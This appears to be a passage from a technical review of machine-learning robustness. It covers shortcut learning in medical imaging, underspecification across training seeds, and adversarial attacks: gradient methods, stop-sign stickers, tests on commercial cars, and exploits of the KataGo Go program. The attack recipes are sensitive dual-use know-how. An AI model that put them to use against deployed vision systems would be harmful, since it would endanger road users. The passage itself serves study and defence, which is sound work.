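A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both and 0.815 in Indiana. It looks as though the network got worse at an unfamiliar hospital. But its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it was no better at telling sick from healthy patients within a familiar hospital than within an unfamiliar one. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.)

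Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Painting over the tokens would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient from emergency X-rays every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

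A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network did so. To test this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The held-out images had the same split as the training images.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
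|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on the held-out test and tended to score lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are each uncertain by about ±0.09, so their exact order means little, but the widening gap between the last two columns is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

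### COVID-19 detectors and the case for looking inside

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these detectors, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system could learn from such data to tell the datasets apart without learning anything about the disease.

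DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detectors using two radiograph datasets. In one, the positive images came largely from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from the NIH. The other was meant to be cleaner, with both kinds of image from a single region. Detectors trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other. Much simpler models had the same gap, so network size did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

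To find out what the detectors were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and arrows that someone had added for publication. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse, and it often added or removed markers. When they edited one positive image by hand to give it the marker from a negative image, the detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. The detector still classified the edited image as positive because its original predicted odds were so high.

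They conclude that developers should have to use explanation tools like these before putting a medical network into clinical use, mainly because a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, if men and women have the disease at different rates everywhere, a network could score well at every hospital partly by recognising a patient's sex. This is a good argument against relying on external tests alone. But in their own study, an external test exposed the problem, and a behavioural test, the marker swap, confirmed one of its causes. The explanation tools narrowed down what to swap.

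The same problem can arise within a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. The drop shows a shift, but it doesn't establish whether a shortcut was responsible.

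### Backgrounds, textures and shapes

A cow on a beach is a common illustration of shortcut learning. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, give a few examples of a commercial image tagger recognising cows in a pasture but missing or mislabelling them by the sea. Their main experiment provides better evidence. They trained a network to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from those locations and from nine new ones in the same region.

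| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The animals were much the same in both places, so a change in species does not explain the gap. Cropping out most of the background cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. The background accounts for part of the gap, but error on the cropped images was still more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones. Lighting, camera angle and the little background left in the crop may explain the rest.

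Other experiments have looked for shortcuts in the objects themselves. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, a common design for images), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that supplied the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only 22.1% of the time.

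A network can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. Its top five guesses included the right class for 70.0% of the images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed pictures were an unfair test. The "texture" included colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut the image into nine pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. With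 36 pieces, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%.

This test also has a weakness. A shuffled image contains edges and breaks unlike anything in the training data, so a network may fail on it for reasons other than the missing cue. Geirhos and colleagues designed their mixed pictures partly to avoid that problem. Both experiments show that older networks relied on small local details more than people do, but the two teams disagree about whether to call those details texture. A claim about which cue a network uses can therefore depend heavily on the test, which matters for anyone trying to certify that a network uses the right one.

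### Medical questions without the picture

Today's general-purpose models train on far more varied data, but they can still do well on a test without using the information it is meant to require. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from medical journals, each with a short case description and at least one image. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, its score fell only 3.7 points without the images, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read a medical image.

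Many of those questions may have been answerable from the text alone. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would get 20%. When they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the model's score without images fell to 20%, which suggests it had been using familiar combinations of questions and options. It may also have seen some of the questions in training, since many are online.

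Guessing well without the image is not dangerous in itself. A medical student who had to answer would also pick the most common diagnosis. GPT-4o, an older model, mostly declined to answer and scored 3.4%, which would be the better behaviour in a clinic. It is more worrying that accuracy fell when Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5 dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

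*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares four models on written medical cases. They did equally well at recognising which cases were urgent, even when the researchers altered the narrative. But when the researchers introduced contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases where the other three models remained correct. The sample is small, and we can't tell from this comparison why GPT-5 behaved differently, because models from different companies differ in their data, design and training.

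### Many rules with the same score

Isolating underspecification requires holding all of those things fixed. Let F be the set of all the networks that a given design could become, one for each setting of its weights, and let L_P(f) be the expected loss of network f in training conditions. The near-equal networks are

F* = { f in F : L_P(f) ≤ L_min + ε },

where L_min is the lowest loss that any network in F achieves and ε is a difference too small to matter. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless if they all behave alike in use. The trouble starts when some of them fail under a distribution Q and others don't, because the procedure selects on L_P alone and has no reason to prefer the good ones.

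Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious, and the recovered. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

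dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Suppose that infections are growing at a rate of 0.25 a day. A disease with β = 1.25 and D = 1 day fits, and so does one with β = 0.3 and D = 20 days. The model gives the share of the population infectious at the peak as

1 − (1 + ln βD) / (βD).

That comes to about 2% for the first disease and 53% for the second. Two forecasters could fit the early data equally well and still disagree 25-fold about how many people will be ill at once. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D that the fitting procedure happened to start from. Epidemiologists solve the problem with outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

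Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, which makes it much easier for different models to reach the same test score. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that different random starting weights led to nearly the same error on inputs from the training distribution. But for any one of the trained networks, some small shift in the inputs could roughly triple its error while hardly affecting the others.

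### Changing only the random seed

To look for underspecification in practical systems, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and other random choices. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal and then ran stress tests. Some tests broke the results down by subgroup, some used shifted data, and others changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed. They looked at whether the networks differed by large amounts, in ways the held-out scores did not predict, and too consistently to be chance.

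The experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. The BiT copies all started from one version that had already been trained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies. The altered images come from ImageNet-C at its strongest setting.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
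| Pixelated images | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out test, and the held-out scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best on those images. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because a line fitted to networks with widely spread scores does little to help choose between networks whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

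The table also shows a limit of the explanation, since most of the loss was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, while changing the seed moved the result by only two or three. On ObjectNet the seed mattered even less. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing only the seed understates underspecification, because developers make many other arbitrary choices. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, also varied settings such as the learning rate and found markedly different out-of-distribution results at nearly identical held-out accuracy. Even a defect common to every seed might not be structural, because the training procedure may consistently produce one rule among several that score equally well.

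Networks with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds gave different answers to 24.5% of the ImageNet images in the classes that ObjectNet covers, and to 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Yet the seed barely changed how many ObjectNet images a network got right.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in networks for medical use, though the evidence is weaker. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the new camera's smaller number of images is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). For ten copies of a skin-disease network, accuracy on one of four skin types varied more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03). One such result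 in four comparisons is not very surprising, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language network from 2018, from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times (trained it further on a specific task). In one task, the networks rated how similar two sentences are. To test for a gender shortcut, the researchers compared each network's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "a man" replaced "a woman", and repeated this for many professions. They then measured how strongly the differences correlated with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between networks, while their scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 at accuracies between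 96.0% and 96.5%. So a network can be accurate without relying heavily on gender, and how much it relies on gender depends partly on the seed.

In a third language task, networks with higher held-out scores also tended to perform better on text with spelling errors, with a correlation of about 0.4. For most of the other stress tests on that task, the correlation was close to zero.

The last case was a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test is a clue to the diagnosis, but it also depends on how the hospital works. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, three designs with five random seeds each. They then altered the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the kidneys. On the altered records, the versions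 were less accurate and differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

In a preliminary experiment, they retrained the network without time stamps, and it did just as well on the held-out test. Removing a cue helps distinguish the two causes. If the held-out score falls, as it did when the X-ray study evened out the pneumonia rates, the training data rewarded using the cue. If the score stays the same, the cue was not necessary for that score.

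### What the remedies fix

More varied data can help with both causes, but only if the added data break the link between the shortcut and the label. Zech and colleagues trained a network on data from two hospitals, but pneumonia was so much more common at one of them that combining the data created the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately broke the link between texture and class by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, up from 22%, and coped better with almost every kind of distortion except blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture brought this back to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the preference for shape, since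 Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that repainted pictures can make networks more robust regardless of which cue they prefer.

Developers who know the conditions in which a model will be used can collect data under those conditions. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) propose a way to do this for wildlife cameras in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. They first run a general animal detector, then train a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. The detector removes some of the background, and the new labels help the classifier adapt to other changes.

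Balancing the groups in the training data removes the advantage of relying on a shortcut. In the two-cue example, if the developer resamples the data so that the shortcut is right only half the time, the sound cue becomes the best guide and the network scores 90% both in training and in use. Zech and colleagues balanced their third X-ray training set in this way, with 5% pneumonia at each hospital. This lowered the AUC on held-out images to 0.739, but made it a good estimate of the AUC in Indiana, 0.732.

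However, a model whose test score accurately predicts its performance in use isn't always the one that performs best. The network trained on all the unbalanced data had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the balanced one, although both figures are very uncertain. It had also learned from several times as many images, so the comparison doesn't show that balancing itself does harm, only that discarding data to achieve balance may reduce performance. Balancing also requires the developer to know the shortcut and to have examples of every combination of cue and label. The early COVID-19 datasets couldn't be balanced this way because they had no positive images from the hospital that supplied the negative ones.

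Ensembles, which average the answers of several networks, address only underspecification. If a shortcut works on the training data, every member will learn it, and the average will use it too. If the members follow different rules, averaging can cancel some of their errors. D'Amour and colleagues averaged up to 50 copies of ResNet-50, which improved accuracy on ImageNet and the stress tests. But on pixelated images, the average of all 50 never beat the best single copy. They suggest that choosing one good network may work better than averaging good and bad ones. Choosing requires a stress test, and because the best of 50 scores is partly luck, the developer should test the chosen network again on new data.

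Stress tests can reveal both kinds of failure, but the right fix depends on the cause. If retrained copies differ, the developer can keep one that passes or add a constraint, such as leaving out the time stamps, which doesn't necessarily lower the held-out score. If every copy fails in the same way, the developer has to change the data or the training method, because picking another seed won't help.

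A stress test covers only the kind of failure it was designed to detect. Among the 100 BERT networks in the third language task, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so passing one was weak evidence of passing another. The results also apply only to the trained network that was tested, not to others with the same design. A hospital that retrains its X-ray network on this year's patients would have to rerun all of its stress tests, even if the held-out score had not changed.

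## How adversarial inputs are found and what they have shown

An adversarial attack searches the allowed changes to an input for one that makes the network's answer wrong. Unlike a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe a suspected weakness, an attack doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular weakness first. The most effective searches use the network's own calculations as a guide.

### The smallest change that works

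Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and described a way to compute them for deep networks. Take an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and pick a wrong label l. The goal is the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

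Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Searching for a label directly is awkward, because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips. The loss changes smoothly, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier problem:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the network gives the target label l a high score, and c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the attacker tries different values of c to find the smallest successful change.

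The search relies on the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change with each pixel. Training already works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss depends on each weight, and continuing that calculation back to the input gives the gradient for the pixels. An attack then changes the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

The method succeeded on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of the answers were still right. They also made AlexNet label pictures of other things "ostrich" by changing pixels by an average of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

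*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same contrast geometrically. In most random directions, an image is far from the boundary where the network's answer changes, but in a few directions the boundary is very close. An attack finds one of those directions.

### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues' method needs many gradient calculations for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one. Their fast gradient sign method computes

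x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where J is the loss for the right answer y, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. If raising a pixel would increase the loss, the attack raises it by the full ε, and otherwise lowers it by ε. Even pixels with a tiny effect use their whole allowance, since the cap applies to each pixel separately and there is nothing to gain by saving it.

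With ε = 0.25, the attack made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits after such a large change because the images are almost pure black and white. On small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

### A worked example

The effect of so many small changes is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which computes the score w · x + b and answers "yes" if it is positive. Changing the image by η changes the score by w · η. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the most damaging choice moves each one by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight. All the effects then add up, and the score moves by

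ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight.

A common image size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes n = 150,528. Let m be 0.001 and ε be 4/255, a change that is hard to see. The score then moves by

(4/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 2.4.

Now suppose that each pixel still changes by 4/255 but a coin toss decides the direction. Most of the effects cancel. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical movement is

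εm√n = (4/255) × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.006.

So the aligned change has about 388 times the effect of the random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. A random change would have to alter each pixel by about six times its full brightness range to have the same effect. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function and starts out 75% confident in the right answer, the aligned change lowers its confidence to 22%, while the random one typically moves it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

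Tests with random noise are a poor guide to how a network will handle attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. The networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, about the same as the network trained without noise.

The calculation above is exact only for linear models. Many deep networks are made of linear pieces, because they use functions such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which is a straight line on either side of zero. If an attack stayed within one piece, the calculation would still hold exactly, with the gradient in place of w. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their attacked versions lay in different pieces. It also found that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the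 assumption behind the simple linear account. The one-step attack still works on deep networks, and aligned changes still do far more damage than random ones, but the figure of 2.4 can't be applied to a deep network with similar weights.

### Many small steps

A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current image. If the slope soon changes, one large step can miss a damaging change nearby. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made a standard attack, takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

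xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π moves the result back into the allowed range. In practice the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit.
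5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

With a cap of 4/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 can end up anywhere from 96 to 104. The one-step attack always moves it to 96 or 104.

The attack was not guaranteed to find anything close to the worst case, since the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values for a given image were all close together, although the altered images were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range. Some of the successful changes pointed away from the gradient at the original image, another sign that the linear account is incomplete.

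"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent. It also acknowledges that inputs with much higher loss could exist where such attacks rarely reach, so a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust.

### Attacking a network without its gradients

Attackers often cannot see the weights of the network they want to fool, so they cannot compute its gradient. They can instead design inputs to fool a different network and try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a simple linear classifier, with a typical change of 0.1 per pixel, then tested them on two deeper networks, which misclassified 35.9% and 27.3% of them. Random noise of the same size caused no errors in either network.

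Transfer was not always that strong. Digits altered to fool the larger of the two deeper networks also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, but transfer in the other direction succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Some apparent transfer was spurious. One classifier misclassified 21.1% of a set of transferred digits, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so transfer does not require shared training images.

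An attacker who can query a system that returns scores can also estimate the gradient, one entry at a time, by changing one pixel value slightly and recording the new score. Estimating every entry for the image in the worked example would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Trying random changes and keeping the best takes fewer queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who does this, following the same strategy as a gradient attack but picking candidate changes to a file at random. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which positions in the file matter most.

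### Stickers on stop signs

The attacks described so far change the numbers fed into a network. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera has to change the physical scene instead, and the same change must work at different distances, from different angles and in different light. The camera may not detect a change of only a few brightness levels.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that would make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They looked for a single pattern δ that minimises

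λ‖M·δ‖ + N + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)].

The last term is the average loss for the attacker's chosen label y* over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, some photographed under different conditions and some altered by computer. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to fit each picture. The mask M confines the pattern to areas that look like ordinary graffiti, N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the penalty for large changes.

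One network read a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs, taken from different positions between 5 and 40 feet away. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot in a car approaching at up to 20 mph. Similar stickers made for a second network caused it to misread the sign in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the sampled frames. Both networks recognised the sign correctly in baseline tests without stickers.

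These conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built both networks and had full access to them. The networks only classified signs and did not have to find them in a scene, so the researchers cropped each picture by hand. With random crops, the attack's average success rate fell to 70% for one network and 60% for the other, although they still gave a wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), other researchers soon found that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time, which locate objects as well as naming them. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

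### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions, even though the researchers had no access to its network. A result from one car is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

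They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. They computed each attack on two publicly available networks and printed the resulting patches. Then they drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

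Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research networks. But both worked on all three runs, against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The laboratory results also poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

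Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are k such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently, then

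chance of hiding a real sign = pᵏ,
chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works on 90% of individual frames hides a sign across ten frames only 35% of the time. If it works on 50% of frames, it hides a real sign about once in a thousand attempts but makes a fake sign appear 99.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the network.

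But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that was fooled remembered them. The cars' networks may differ too much from the research networks for most attacks to transfer.

The tests were also small, with three runs per combination, and the cars travelled at only 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so one failed combination proves little, but 28 together are strong evidence that these attacks do not work reliably across cars. The tests covered driver assistance, and a missing symbol on a dashboard is less dangerous than a missed sign in a car that drives itself.

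### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

Attacks may succeed because image networks are not good enough yet. The board game Go can test that idea, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. These programs also learn by playing against copies of themselves, which should expose weaknesses that an opponent could use.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a network with a search that looks ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. The attacking program could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights, and it trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo.

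The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another attacker, trained against the protected version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting well beyond human strength. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits, which can take over an hour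 per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo came from exploiting a specific weakness. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

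The researchers also compared the network's activations on a position containing a ring with those on a position where one different stone broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few groups of them differed sharply. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same groups in a similar way. This is a useful lead on the cause, but the attack had already supplied the positions to compare, so it does not show that anyone could have found the weakness by inspecting the network first.

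### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 at only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, in case the convolutional design had caused the problem. They then trained an attacker against each defence.

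| Version of the program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used a form of the ring strategy. The variations look minor to people, who defend against them equally easily, but each defence failed to cover the next variation. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, winning 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

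The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program that went through nine rounds, an attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 42% at 65,536 visits needed about a quarter of the computation that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation and that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, though none of their defences did.

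A developer who tested the repaired KataGo only against the original attacker would have seen a nearly perfect record. That record was misleading because the test games came from the same attacker that the repair was designed to beat, much as a good held-out score is misleading because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

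Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on defending against small changes does not address a realistic security problem. This work usually assumes that an attacker is given an image and may alter it only slightly. Real attackers can often choose their own starting image, and many have no reason to hide their changes.

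Gilmer and colleagues' clearest example is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video. Viewers want to see the match and will tolerate a cropped picture or a large border, so the attacker only has to keep the fight watchable. The researchers report that such attacks do happen, commonly by cropping the video or filming a television screen. A defence that works only against invisible changes to pixels would do little to stop these attacks.

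Evidence from computer security supports the same conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who drew on industry experience and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders cannot see these systems' weights or easily query them, and they can't alter one property of network traffic without affecting others, whereas every pixel in an image can change independently. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

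This is decent evidence that gradient attacks are uncommon, but weaker evidence that they never occur. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviewed nine sources on testing robustness and found no field studies that tracked attacks on systems in use. Nine is a small sample, but without such studies many incidents could go unnoticed. Someone who finds a file that slipped past a detector may also be unable to tell how the attacker made it.

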